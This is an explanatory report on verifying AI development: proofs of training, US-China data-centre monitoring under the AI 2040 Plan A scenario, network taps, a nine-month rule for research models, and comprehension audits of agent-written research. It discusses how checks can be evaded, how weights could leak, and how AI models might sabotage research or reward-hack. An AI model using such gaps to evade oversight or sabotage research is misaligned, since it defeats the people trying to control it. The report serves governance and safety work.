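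Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems and identify three as critical. One is to make attention, the part of a model that relates words to one another, repeatable with little overhead. Another is to match the numbers in a model with the bytes that a network tap captures, whose layout changes with the network software's settings. The riskiest is to prove that backpropagation, the calculation that works backwards through the layers to find the slope ∇L, was done correctly. They say nobody has yet done this in the arithmetic that chips use for a transformer, the usual design of a language model, with even a million weights. A fundamental obstacle here, they say, would force them to redesign the protocol.

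Proofs of training have advanced further for other kinds of network. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists Kaizen, a 2024 system that proved backpropagation for an image-recognition network with 10.1 million weights. Kaizen needed 882 seconds per training step, so proving 100,000 steps one after another would take about 2.8 years. Proofs about running a finished model are much more advanced. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes sampled proofs for models with up to 70 billion weights. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is harder to prove because it involves far more computation, often includes randomness and depends on everything that happened earlier in the run.

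Another gap is the origin of the initial weights. A developer could secretly train a model elsewhere, commit to its weights as W₀, and then honestly carry out a small declared run. The running total would omit the secret computation. Choi and colleagues' seed rule would prevent this for a model trained from scratch, because the dataset would determine the starting weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues plan to add a check on the initial weights.

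Storage limits which steps an auditor can challenge. One copy of Llama 3.1 405B's weights is 810 gigabytes, so the developer would need 81 terabytes to keep the last 100 steps and 81 petabytes to keep every step of a 100,000-step run. It could save occasional checkpoints and recalculate the steps between them, but only if training is exactly repeatable. If the developer cannot produce the records for a challenged step, the auditor must treat this as a failure and not pick another step. Otherwise, the developer could delete the records whenever the auditor chose a step it wanted to hide.

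### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof would be evidence, within the limits of sampling, that the developer followed its declared recipe and that the recipe obeyed certain rules. It would not show what the model had learned, and neither would an exact repeat of the training run.

The auditor also would not learn whether the recipe was wise. The secrecy that makes the protocol acceptable to rivals prevents the auditor from spotting mistakes, because the auditor sees only a fingerprint of the specification. The developer can prove that the hidden specification has some property, but only if someone has thought of the property beforehand and defined it precisely enough for a program to check. "Uses no reinforcement learning" can be defined this precisely, but nobody knows how to do the same for "produces an honest model".

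Liang and colleagues instead have the developer prove the finished model's test score without revealing its weights. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so it can't tailor the model to them. By adding up timings for the main parts of the calculation, the researchers estimate that a proof would take 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The time does not depend on how long the developer trained the model.

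A developer could combine the two methods by applying a test proof to the final weights from a training proof. A rival would then know that a declared recipe had produced a model with a certain score, without seeing the recipe or the model. The score would still have the weaknesses of any behavioural test.

### When an agent changes the recipe

The commitment C covers the specification, the data and the initial weights, so a change to any of them produces a different C. If a research agent changes the recipe between runs, the developer has to publish a new commitment and produce a new genesis proof before training the successor. What it must commit to again depends on the change:

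| Change | New commitment needed for |
|---|---|
| A different method of updating the weights | the specification |
| More layers or larger ones | the specification and the initial weights |
| New, refiltered or model-written documents | the dataset |
| Starting from the previous model's weights | the initial weights, which should match the previous run's final root |
| A higher limit on computing power | the declared limits |
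| An operation or chip that the checking program does not support | the specification, after an update to the public checking program |

A change in the middle of a run would presumably work the same way. The developer would close the chain, commit to the current weights as the new W₀ and start a new chain.

This would be cheap for large runs, since Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the cost of a small genesis proof at about $1,000. But agents also run many small experiments, and a certificate might have to exempt those below a certain size. The exempt experiments would still influence the next recipe, and the auditor would have no record of them.

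Committing to a new recipe does not show that it is acceptable, because the earlier audit covered a different one. With a bounded recipe, the developer might be able to prove that the old and new specifications differ only in permitted ways, for example that the number of layers has changed but remains below 150. The protocol does not include such a proof, although developers can prove similar properties of a hidden specification. An open recipe has no list of permitted changes, so the change would have to trigger recertification.

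The commitment also omits how the developer made the dataset. If an agent rewrites the program that filters the documents, the auditor sees a new root but not the reason for it. To follow the provenance rule, the developer would have to commit to the filtering program and to the exact version of any model that wrote or selected documents. The developer could then take a random sample of the documents and prove that the declared version had produced them. This would use proofs about running a model, which are closer to practical use than proofs about training.

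Agents could also launch ten runs, each with its own valid commitment, and submit only the model that scores highest on an acceptance test. That score would be weaker evidence than it seemed, as with repeated attempts at the intensive-care alarm's test. The developer would therefore have to account for every commitment it published, including those for runs it abandoned.

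## What rival states could check in each other's data centers

A developer could account for every training run it declares and still run another in a building its rival doesn't know about. A state that relied on a rival's process certificate would therefore need to check the rival's computers as well as its records. The AI Futures Project, headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the most detailed plan for doing this, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. The plan describes year by year how the United States and China could let each other watch their frontier AI research. In the scenario, this delays superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends Plan A but does not predict that it will happen.

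### Declared sites and a joint pause

The deal assumes that each side will cheat if it can. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, explains that the two governments would begin by taking joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make. They would also trace existing chips through the manufacturers' customer records and move them to declared data centres, or "whitesites", where each side's auditors could inspect the other's machines. Satellite images provide an independent check on where large data centres are, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out, but they do not show what the chips are computing.

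The AI Futures Project estimates that the two sides could find 98.5% of existing chips. If the world had 20 million chips, the missing 1.5% would be 300,000, about 18 times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Alexander reports that the group estimates a hidden project of this relative size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In *Additional Research for Plan A*, the group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

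In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 sets out a sequence in which each country declares its computing power, all new training stops, the governments negotiate, and training resumes under joint rules. During the pause, data centres may still run finished models for customers (inference), so auditors need a way to tell inference from training.

One way is to change the wiring. Machines that train a model together constantly exchange large updates to its weights, while machines that serve customers mostly exchange text. Auditors could remove the fast network between racks of chips and limit each rack to, say, 10 megabytes per second. Text would still get through easily. An update to a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take

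10¹² / 10⁷ = 100,000 seconds

or about 28 hours, and a training run needs many thousands of updates.

A cheat could send smaller updates less often. Engineers have trained a model with 72 billion weights by exchanging heavily compressed updates every 30 steps. With the same compression, an update for a trillion weights would be about 27 gigabytes and take 46 minutes to send under the wiring limit. If 30 steps took 5 minutes, training would run at about a tenth of its normal speed. The limit would therefore slow secret training but not prevent it, so auditors would also have to check samples of the work.

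When training resumes, the two governments set a ceiling on how capable new models may be and raise it together. To discourage either side from leaving, each builds its new data centres within the other's reach, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each owner would be expected to destroy its own chips before the rival could seize them. The scenario calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

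### Total research transparency

In the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, research resumes under a rule called total research transparency. Companies may train models and run experiments only in special research data centres. They still own the machines, but US and Chinese monitors ensure that everything done there is recorded. Model weights and some of the data go into a database that nobody can read directly. Code, prompts and the written reasoning of AI systems go into another, from which anyone in the world can request material. Members of the public can also buy computing time and experiment on unfinished models. Research agents must run inside these centres, under extra controls, because the plan puts them in its highest risk category.

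The plan limits the data leaving a research centre to about 1 megabyte per second to stop anyone from stealing the weights. People bid for this capacity, and everything that leaves is published. At that rate, a trillion weights at one byte each could still leave in 11.6 days. Much of the protection comes instead from publication, because a thief would have to hide the weights in traffic that everyone can examine. If only one byte in a thousand could carry stolen weights unnoticed, the theft would take about 32 years.

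Under Plan A, rivals read the recipe and keep reading it as it changes. This is almost the opposite of a zero-knowledge proof, which hides the recipe from the auditor. Successors don't inherit a certificate, and nobody has to define in advance which changes are large enough to need a new audit.

In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which lets a model pick up new skills after release. Regulators judge models by studying them before release, so the discovery would undermine their approach. Outsiders notice it quickly, American regulators object, and the two presidents argue until both countries ban continual learning. A process certificate would have caught the discovery only if someone had already written a recertification trigger that covered it.

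Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a researcher at the independent evaluator METR, describes this as the main benefit. When METR assessed risk at AI companies, its staff had to choose their questions in advance and justify each one. A friend of the researcher compared the process to checking a building's security by asking whether the owners know of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints. With continuous access, outsiders could follow up on things they had not thought to ask about and object when a company broke the spirit of a loosely worded rule.

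AI systems would have to read most of the records because there are too many for people to read. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026 alone, and a person reading one per second without a break would need almost 32 years to read a billion. Each government would therefore need a reason to trust the AI systems it used.

### Objections to the plan

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the scenario's plan explains how each side could see and disable the other's computers, but not how the two would agree on what to ban. In the 2031 example, they settle the matter with threats. Governments would hesitate to expose their economies to a rival on those terms. In a later comment, the essay's author adds that nuclear deterrence has worked partly because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the warning of dangerous AI research might be a disagreement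 among experts.

One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure. The author argued that even without one, research transparency and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation. That may be true, but it does not address the worry that governments would refuse to sign. A process certificate has an advantage here because the two sides would have to agree on the rules before relying on it.

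The same critic doubts that China would accept such an invasive deal, since it may not expect to fall behind. The critic also warns that equipment for inspecting AI traffic would let governments read what everyone asks AI systems. The plan's author concedes that China would have less reason to sign if it were confident of catching up, but says the United States might then have more. The author adds that the plan would still work if companies left a much larger share of customers' requests unrecorded.

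Algorism's *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points to a different gap, which is that no device can check how officials judge the evidence monitoring produces. In the plan's own account of how it might fail, the monitoring works and officials approve unsafe research anyway. The 737 MAX case supports this objection, since FAA staff observed the more powerful version of MCAS in flight tests without revisiting the safety assessment. Algorism's remedy is a code of conduct that includes telling the truth and repairing mistakes. This seems weak, because an official who can explain away a warning can do the same with a breach of the code.

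Publishing research also gives it to anyone with hidden chips. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* offers rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak under three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|
| Total research transparency | about 67% |
| Researchers and auditors work inside a secure boundary but may leave, and only approved reports are released | about 47% |
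| Researchers and auditors may not leave or communicate with the outside | about 14% |

The group says it has no security expertise and would like experts to make their own estimates. The first two rows differ only slightly because people can memorise an algorithm and take it out of the building. The group accepts this leakage because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects, and it expects public scrutiny to improve regulation. It also wants companies to discover fewer new algorithms in the first place.

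Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement questioned whether companies would do so. One feared that someone would publish an algorithm efficient enough to make modest, unmonitored computers dangerous, and wanted legal limits on sharing AI research. Kokotajlo replied that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to stricter measures if they became politically possible. Another commenter imagined an Indian company that publishes too little about a new training method. By the time an understaffed American regulator works out what the company did, several others have copied it and nobody wants a diplomatic fight.

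One argument for the plan was that companies would lose interest in new algorithms if they had to share them at once. But a company can gain from being first, and researchers like to publish. According to a commenter who cites a podcast interview, a member of the group behind the plan has since accepted that slowing algorithmic progress must depend mainly on regulation, with transparency helping. If so, the two governments would need to agree on rules and ways to check compliance, even under total transparency.

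### Six layers of checks

Rivals could use the same tools to check narrower agreements than Plan A. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) stresses that governments have to turn broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. It describes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based methods, which Shih, Song and colleagues consider complementary but not equally mature.

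A more detailed scheme has six layers. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate devices attached to the machines, and three depend on people. Each layer could in principle detect violations without the others.

A chip's built-in features let it sign a statement about the code it has run. The statement is evidence that a particular program ran on a particular chip, provided that the rival trusts the manufacturer. Chinese officials, for example, might suspect an American chipmaker of giving its secret keys to an American data centre, which could then forge the statements.

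The attached devices are network taps, like those in the protocol for proving training runs, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use. Taps can support detailed claims about what a data centre computes, while power sensors can support only simple ones, such as that a supposedly idle building is idle.

People can check what the devices miss. Inspectors can confirm that nobody has bypassed a tap, and employees can reveal a site that has no taps. *Summary* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, notes that whistleblower programmes have helped to expose misconduct in other sensitive industries. Interviews would let employees report problems without having to approach anyone first. But an employee who reports a secret government project risks punishment by that government, and the rival state could do little to prevent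 it.

The six layers are not fully independent. Suppose each would miss a certain violation 30% of the time. If they failed independently, all six would miss it only 0.3⁶, or 0.07%, of the time. But an undeclared site has no taps or sensors, and its chips do not report to a verifier, so only the three layers that depend on people would remain. Together, those three would miss the violation 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the time. Because a single hidden run breaks a promise not to train, a state must account for all its chips to show that it has kept the promise. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this burden of proving a negative among the main difficulties.

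### Taps and recomputation

Network taps are the most promising way to check what happens at a declared site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a tap on every data cable between a group of AI machines and the outside world. The taps record fingerprints of the data, and the auditor can later challenge the developer to produce the data behind any fingerprint.

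*If you can't trust then verify* describes how this could work for a finished model. The data centre's operator stores every input, typically a user's prompt, for an agreed time and supplies a short description of each. Thousands of times a day, the verifier picks an output to audit. An on-site machine can then run the declared model on the stored input again and compare the result with the fingerprint. The verifier always chooses the output, so the operator can't prepare the answers in advance.

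Sampling reduces the number of messages the verifier has to check. If it checks one message in a million, secret training that needs 100 million undeclared messages has a chance of less than 10⁻⁴³ of going undetected. A violation that needs only 10,000 would go undetected 99% of the time. Sampled proofs of training have the same weakness.

The two sides also have to agree on whose machine repeats the work. A machine supplied by the verifier might leak the developer's secrets, but if the developer supplies it, the verifier can't be sure which program it runs. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* separates the powerful machines that repeat the work from small, simple devices that calculate fingerprints, compare results and control what information leaves. The repeated work takes place in rooms with no outside network connection. *There is no need for mutually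 trusted chips* presents the same system, which appeals to rivals mainly because it doesn't require chips that both sides trust.

Such a room would protect model weights better than algorithms. If one kilobit per second leaked, a trillion weights at one byte each would take about 250 years to escape, while a 10-kilobyte description of a new algorithm would take 80 seconds. Inspectors might therefore have to accept that some algorithms would leak, as the AI Futures Project also concluded.

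The MIRI system could support claims about which models a data centre runs, for what purposes, and whether it is training models or only doing inference. A count of total computing power would show less. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends starting from computing power because it is measurable and few actors control it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* objects that totals reveal little about compliance, since the same amount of computation can produce very different models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on computing power in its examples, but calls them a proxy. It would ideally base approval on a reasoned case that a model is safe, but considers AI safety too poorly understood for this.

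### What the pilots have shown

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware firm Amodo Design, describes two pilots that are testing parts of this technology. One combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. In the other, the startup Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, and a government-funded team is trying to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which makes the results more credible than a company's own demonstration. The paper describes both pilots as under way and reports no results from either.

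As a supporting measure, auditors could slow secret training by regularly wiping each rack's memory, so that the rack could not accumulate changes to a model. Amodo's first attempt was discouraging because a provable wipe apparently took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes of memory untouched. Moving the storage drives out of the rack might cut the time to 43 minutes, but nobody seems to have shown this on a working system.

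The taps have unsolved problems too. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* explains that a tap diverts part of the light in an optical cable, and engineers do not yet know whether they would need to amplify what remains. Factories would also have to produce enough taps for the enormous traffic inside a data centre. Alexander expects the monitoring technology for Plan A to take one to two years to prepare. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that in mid-2026 researchers had mostly agreed on what a minimal working version should contain. So the case for these tools rests on designs and calculations, and a government could not yet install them and rely on the result.

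### Checking the four parts of a certificate

Even if the tools work as intended, they would reveal more about some parts of a research process than others:

| Part of the process | Evidence a rival could check | What it would show | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | Fingerprints of the code, and random steps repeated in a sealed room | The declared code produced the recorded results | Whether the code is wise, unless the rival may read it |
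| Data pipelines | Fingerprints of incoming data, and samples of model-written data produced again | Where most of the data came from | Small harmful additions, and the true origin of text from outside |
| Objectives | The declared graders, and samples of answers graded again | The declared graders gave the recorded scores | Which tendencies the scores reward |
| Constraints on research agents | Access settings, attempts to break them, and samples of agents' work repeated | Which model did the sampled work, and with what access | Actions outside the sample, and what the agents were aiming at |

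Inspectors may be able to verify 90% of a model's training data even where they cannot verify all of it. In a dataset of a billion documents, the remaining 10% is 100 million documents, and about 250 can alter a model's behaviour. A rival state could therefore check a promise to take most data from approved sources, but not the provenance rule proposed for a process certificate, which bars uncertified models from contributing any data.

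To check a developer's training objectives, a rival state could rerun the declared grader to confirm that the developer used it. The rival would still have to test the resulting models for reward hacking.

### Only older models may do research

Rules for research agents look easier to enforce, and the AI Futures Project has proposed an unusually simple one. Its *How to pace the US frontier*, published shortly after Plan A, suggests that companies be allowed to use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The nine-month figure is a best guess. The group wrote the rule for US companies but thinks similar measures could work internationally.

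The rule would greatly slow how quickly one model follows another. If a new model arrives every month and can immediately help to build the next, 20 generations take less than two years. With a nine-month wait before each handover, 20 handovers would take at least 15 years.

It would also give inspectors time. A 90-day inspection that began when training ended would finish about six months before the model could do any research. A model that failed would be kept out of the research process, so the developer would not have to discard months of later work.

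A rival could check the rule in two steps. The developer would publish a fingerprint of each model's weights when training ended, which would establish the model's age. The rival would then choose samples of the research work and have them rerun with the declared weights. If the results differed, a newer model might have done the work. Any further training would change the weights and the fingerprint, so the developer could not secretly improve an old model and keep its original date.

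Somebody would still have to decide what counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project believes auditors could learn to do this with practice. It wants to exempt safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. A customer who debugs ordinary software with the newest model may be solving a problem that also occurs in training code. Since the rule lets companies sell new models before using them for research, outsiders could also make discoveries with those models and publish them.

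If inspectors cannot detect a model's tendency to approve shortcuts, the model can pass it on at nine months old just as it could when new. But the delay would postpone the use of models capable enough to sabotage the research they do, which is one of the group's reasons for the proposal. The group projects that the rule would allow faster progress at first than limits on computing power for research would, and slower progress once models become very capable. It also says it has evaluated the idea in less depth than its main recommendations.

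The group thinks auditors working inside the companies would be enough for a purely American rule, because a company is unlikely to tamper physically with its own data centres. A government might do so, or might interfere with equipment before delivery, so an international version would need hardware such as network taps.

### The advantage of starting first

Even a state that wanted to wait might start a self-improving AI programme because it feared that its rival would. A simple game shows how verification could change this. Suppose each state values the outcome at 3 if both wait and at 1 if both start. If only one starts, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by starting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they both waited than if they both started.

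Now suppose that the rival has a probability p of detecting the start early enough to start too. A state that breaks the agreement can expect

4(1 − p) + 1p = 4 − 3p

which is less than 3 if p is above one third. Fairly weak verification would therefore be enough. But if starting alone were worth 10, p would have to exceed 7/9, or about 78%. The more valuable a head start in self-improvement seems, the better the verification has to be.

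Governments might also fear losing control of their own system. If that fear reduced the value of starting alone from 4 to 2, each would wait if it thought the other was more than 50% likely to wait. Verification would then mainly reassure each government that the other was waiting.

Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement disagreed about whether governments would cheat. One argued that each country could always gain power by building a slightly more capable AI than the agreement allowed. Another thought that governments frightened enough to sign would also be too frightened to cheat. If governments disagree in the same way, the more frightened one could accept inspections that would not deter the other.

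### Demand for verification

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI developers called for such tools in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026. They asked the US government to support international work on tools and institutions that would make it possible "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not specify when development should slow down.

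In its recommendations on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, similarly asks the US government to use its talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. It also recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on the necessary technology.

Those talks grew out of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that competition over chips, military uses and commercial leadership makes the talks vulnerable to disputes over access and verification. In September, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel and hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round of talks in November, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US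 Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

The announced agenda is much narrower than Plan A. On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The two countries also plan a channel through which each could quickly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Assessing finished models and reporting incidents would not require either country to reveal how it builds its models.

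Some Chinese researchers have shown interest in stronger checks. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong argues that outsiders should not have to accept developers' records on trust. Dong points to cryptography that can prove something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Such a proof is closer to a process certificate than to Plan A's open research.

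Kokotajlo now favours regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast interview. He previously thought an agreement with China had to come first. He argues that slowing American research would slow Chinese research too, because much of China's progress builds on it. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. American regulators could use that time to test the nine-month rule on their own companies, with auditors who already have access, before asking China to accept it.

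## Auditing the research process inside an AI company

An auditor inside a company can ask researchers what they built and why, which is not possible with fingerprints or network taps. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors pick a piece of research and require the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, the company would have to stop any work that depended on it.

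A process certificate might require a person to approve every change to the training recipe. A comprehension audit tests whether that person understood the changes they approved. Approval without understanding is a practical worry, since Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, has written that he barely looks at raw code any more. No company has tried these audits yet.

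### Ninety minutes of questions

The audits apply to "contributions", meaning pieces of work that change a company's products or beliefs. A contribution could be a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training recipe, and it might include hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, no matter how much AI did.

Auditors would first learn how the company works, then track its code changes, experiments and use of computing power. They would carry out a fixed number of audits in each period. They would choose some contributions because they were important or new, or because of a warning sign, such as a team whose output had tripled while its reviewers commented less, and others at random, so that the results could show trends. The auditors would prepare before telling the team responsible for a contribution about the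 audit, and would give it too little notice to cram.

At the meeting, the team may use AI tools to find and display its work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. Nobody has to know everything, as long as someone in the team can answer each question. Team members must disclose anything they learned only after finishing the work, because the audit concerns what they understood at the time. The required depth depends on the subject:

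| Required understanding | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep | Design, how the software behaves, and how the team did the research |
| Good familiarity | Main findings and the analysis of results |
| No more than the field as a whole has | The model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour |

The last row is unavoidable because every team would fail without it. But it lets researchers pass by explaining exactly how a grader works, even if they don't know what tendencies it will produce in a model.

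### Failing, appealing and stopping work

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, which they had Claude draft. In one, a five-person team has built a program that tries many training settings and automatically passes the best model to other teams. Coding agents wrote about 70% of the program. The team's leader explains the design well and says the program ignores runs that stop early. An auditor asks to see where it does this, and the team finds that the program instead replaces the missing scores with the median of the completed runs.

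Suppose the program averages three scores, and the median for each is 70. A run that scores 90 on the first test and then crashes would get (90 + 70 + 70) / 3, or 76.7, because the program replaces the missing scores with medians. It would beat a completed run with scores of 80, 75 and 70, which average 75. Nobody on the team knows whether something like this has happened, so the team fails. Yet reviewers had looked at every change to the program, and it had passed its automated tests.

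In the other case, an engineer sees a benchmark result swing by six points, reruns the benchmark and reports the second result. The engineer cannot justify dropping the first result, but knows what happened and what remains unexplained. The team passes, with advice to be more rigorous. Bodkin and colleagues don't want to fail people for errors of scientific judgement that they can discuss openly, because that would encourage them to hide mistakes. A pass is therefore weak evidence that the research is correct.

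Auditors can also give a conditional pass, with a deadline, for gaps in less critical areas or after an expert has left. A single critical gap results in a failure. The company must then hold back every system that depends on the work, including systems for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. The same restrictions apply if the meeting doesn't take place in time.

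The team can appeal to a review board, which might be a regulator, an accrediting body or the company's own oversight team. The restrictions stay in force during the appeal. The board should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, so that the team can't use the time before the appeal to study. After repeated failures, or a failure in a critical system, the responsible unit would lose its authority to release anything and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. Individuals would face no discipline. The company's own managers would enforce these rules, with auditors monitoring them, so the scheme shares some of the weakness of the FAA's delegation to Boeing.

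### Human review in open-source projects

No leading AI company publishes figures on how well its staff understand the work of their agents. Bodkin and colleagues therefore looked for signs of declining attention in public code. They collected pull requests, which are proposed code changes, from 2,135 projects run by 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026.

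By the second quarter of 2026, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI-written code. The median regular contributor submitted about 17,700 lines of code that quarter, up from about 6,300 in early 2024. Reviewers commented much less on each line:

| Accepted changes | Early 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected: share that another person reviewed | 77% | 79% |
| AI use detected: share that another person reviewed | – | 71% |
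| No AI use detected: comments per 1,000 lines | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| AI use detected: comments per 1,000 lines | – | 1.4 |
| Accounts submitting changes in bulk: share that another person reviewed | 49% | 20% |

The fall in comments is partly a result of larger changes. Where the researchers detected no AI use, the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while comments per change fell by about a quarter, from about 1.45 in early 2024 to 1.1 in June 2026. The line counts include automatically generated files, which may need little comment.

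The bottom row covers 42 accounts that each had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter. In the 332 projects that were active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' changes in June 2026, so the steep fall came mostly from other projects. The gap between changes with and without detected AI use disappears if projects are weighted by their number of contributors.

These figures suggest that reviewers are giving less attention to each review. They are only indirect evidence about comprehension, because they measure how people review others' work, whereas an audit would test how well people understand their own. Practices inside the leading companies may also differ from those in open-source projects.

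### Whether people can keep up

Lermen (2026) estimates in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* how far agents' output could exceed what people can read. Ten thousand agents, each writing 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, would produce almost 10¹² tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time could read about 10⁸ words a day. The gap is roughly 10,000 to one, and Lermen expects it to reach a million to one by 2030 as computing power grows.

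Comprehension audits avoid part of this problem because a team has to understand only the design, the important behaviour and the findings, and can ignore most of what its agents wrote. But the team then depends on summaries, often written by the same agents, and people can explain a false summary fluently. The leader in the first fictional case gave a good account of the design but was wrong about the code. An auditor would discover such an error only by checking the right part of the code.

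Lermen also expects people to stop checking a system that is usually right. The prospect of an audit might keep them checking. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well than those who didn't. If AI use itself weakens understanding, the prospect of an audit may not be enough to restore it.

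The startup Recursive and researchers led by Lu reject human understanding as a condition and want to automate AI research without people inspecting it, though both acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this safely. Bodkin and colleagues would require human understanding until someone makes a strong case that research is safe without it, and they would not accept review by another AI as a substitute. Nuclear plant operators already have to pass knowledge exams, but the theory behind reactors is much better established than the theory behind language models.

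The requirement seems workable while people still choose the direction of research and can follow the main results. If agents chose the experiments too, people would have to study each result before accepting it, so research could go no faster than people could understand the results.

### What a sample would miss

Random audits are good at finding a widespread loss of understanding, just as random checks of a training run are good at finding widespread cheating. If 25% of contributions would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. These figures assume that auditors recognise every failure they meet. If they recognised only 70%, the 25% case would require 24 audits instead of 17.

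Auditors can do better by spreading their audits across teams. Suppose a company has 20 equally productive teams and one of them understands nothing it accepts. Seventeen random audits would have a 58% chance of reaching that team, while auditing every team once would be certain to reach it. Neither method is likely to catch a single dangerous contribution, so auditors would have to rely on warning signs to find one.

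A rival state would also worry because comprehension audits detect ignorance but not bad intentions. A researcher who deliberately added a harmful grading instruction could explain accurately how it worked and lie about its purpose. The company could also keep a project secret from the auditors. Bodkin and colleagues think large projects would be difficult to hide, because companies track who uses large amounts of computing power. That tracking would not protect a rival if the company's managers were hiding the project.

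### The cost in speed

The meetings themselves would take little time. A proposed pilot would run 22 audits over three months, enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if 10% of contributions would fail. Two auditors would together spend about 1,000 hours on it and the company's staff about 150, excluding the auditors' initial training. At the same rate, 90 audits a quarter would need about eight full-time auditors. They must be as expert as the researchers they question, and such people are scarce.

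The pilot would carry no penalties. Two auditors grading separately would have to agree at least 90% of the time. If the auditors found no gaps in the staff's understanding, they could not tell whether the staff understood their work well or the audit was too weak to expose gaps.

The larger burden would be the time researchers spend understanding their agents' work. Suppose a researcher needs one hour to understand what would once have taken ten hours to produce. Even if agents did the work instantly, the researcher could be at most ten times as productive as before. A company that dropped the requirement would not have this limit, and its competitors would feel pressure to drop it too. Bodkin and colleagues therefore think common standards backed by law would be the strongest protection.

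### What existing audits and laws examine

AI companies already undergo some audits of how they work, the most established of which is certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Certifiers check that a company has the required management procedures, but they do not test whether its staff understand the systems they build. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates that cover model development. Neither publishes its statement of applicability, the document listing which of the standard's controls it applies, so outsiders know little about what the certified processes contain. Bodkin and colleagues suggest comprehension audits as an extra set of controls under this standard.

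AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. It covers evaluators' access to AI systems, data and documents but does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who wrote it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines four AI assurance levels. AAL-1 provides limited assurance through an audit of fixed length. From AAL-2 upwards, auditors spend months inside the company, examine its governance, security and safety processes as well as its systems, and interview staff about how things work in practice. AAL-4 provides very high assurance through continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. An agreement between rival states would need at least AAL-4, because each state would have to assume that the other's government might help a company cheat.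 Comprehension audits need only the access that comes with AAL-2.

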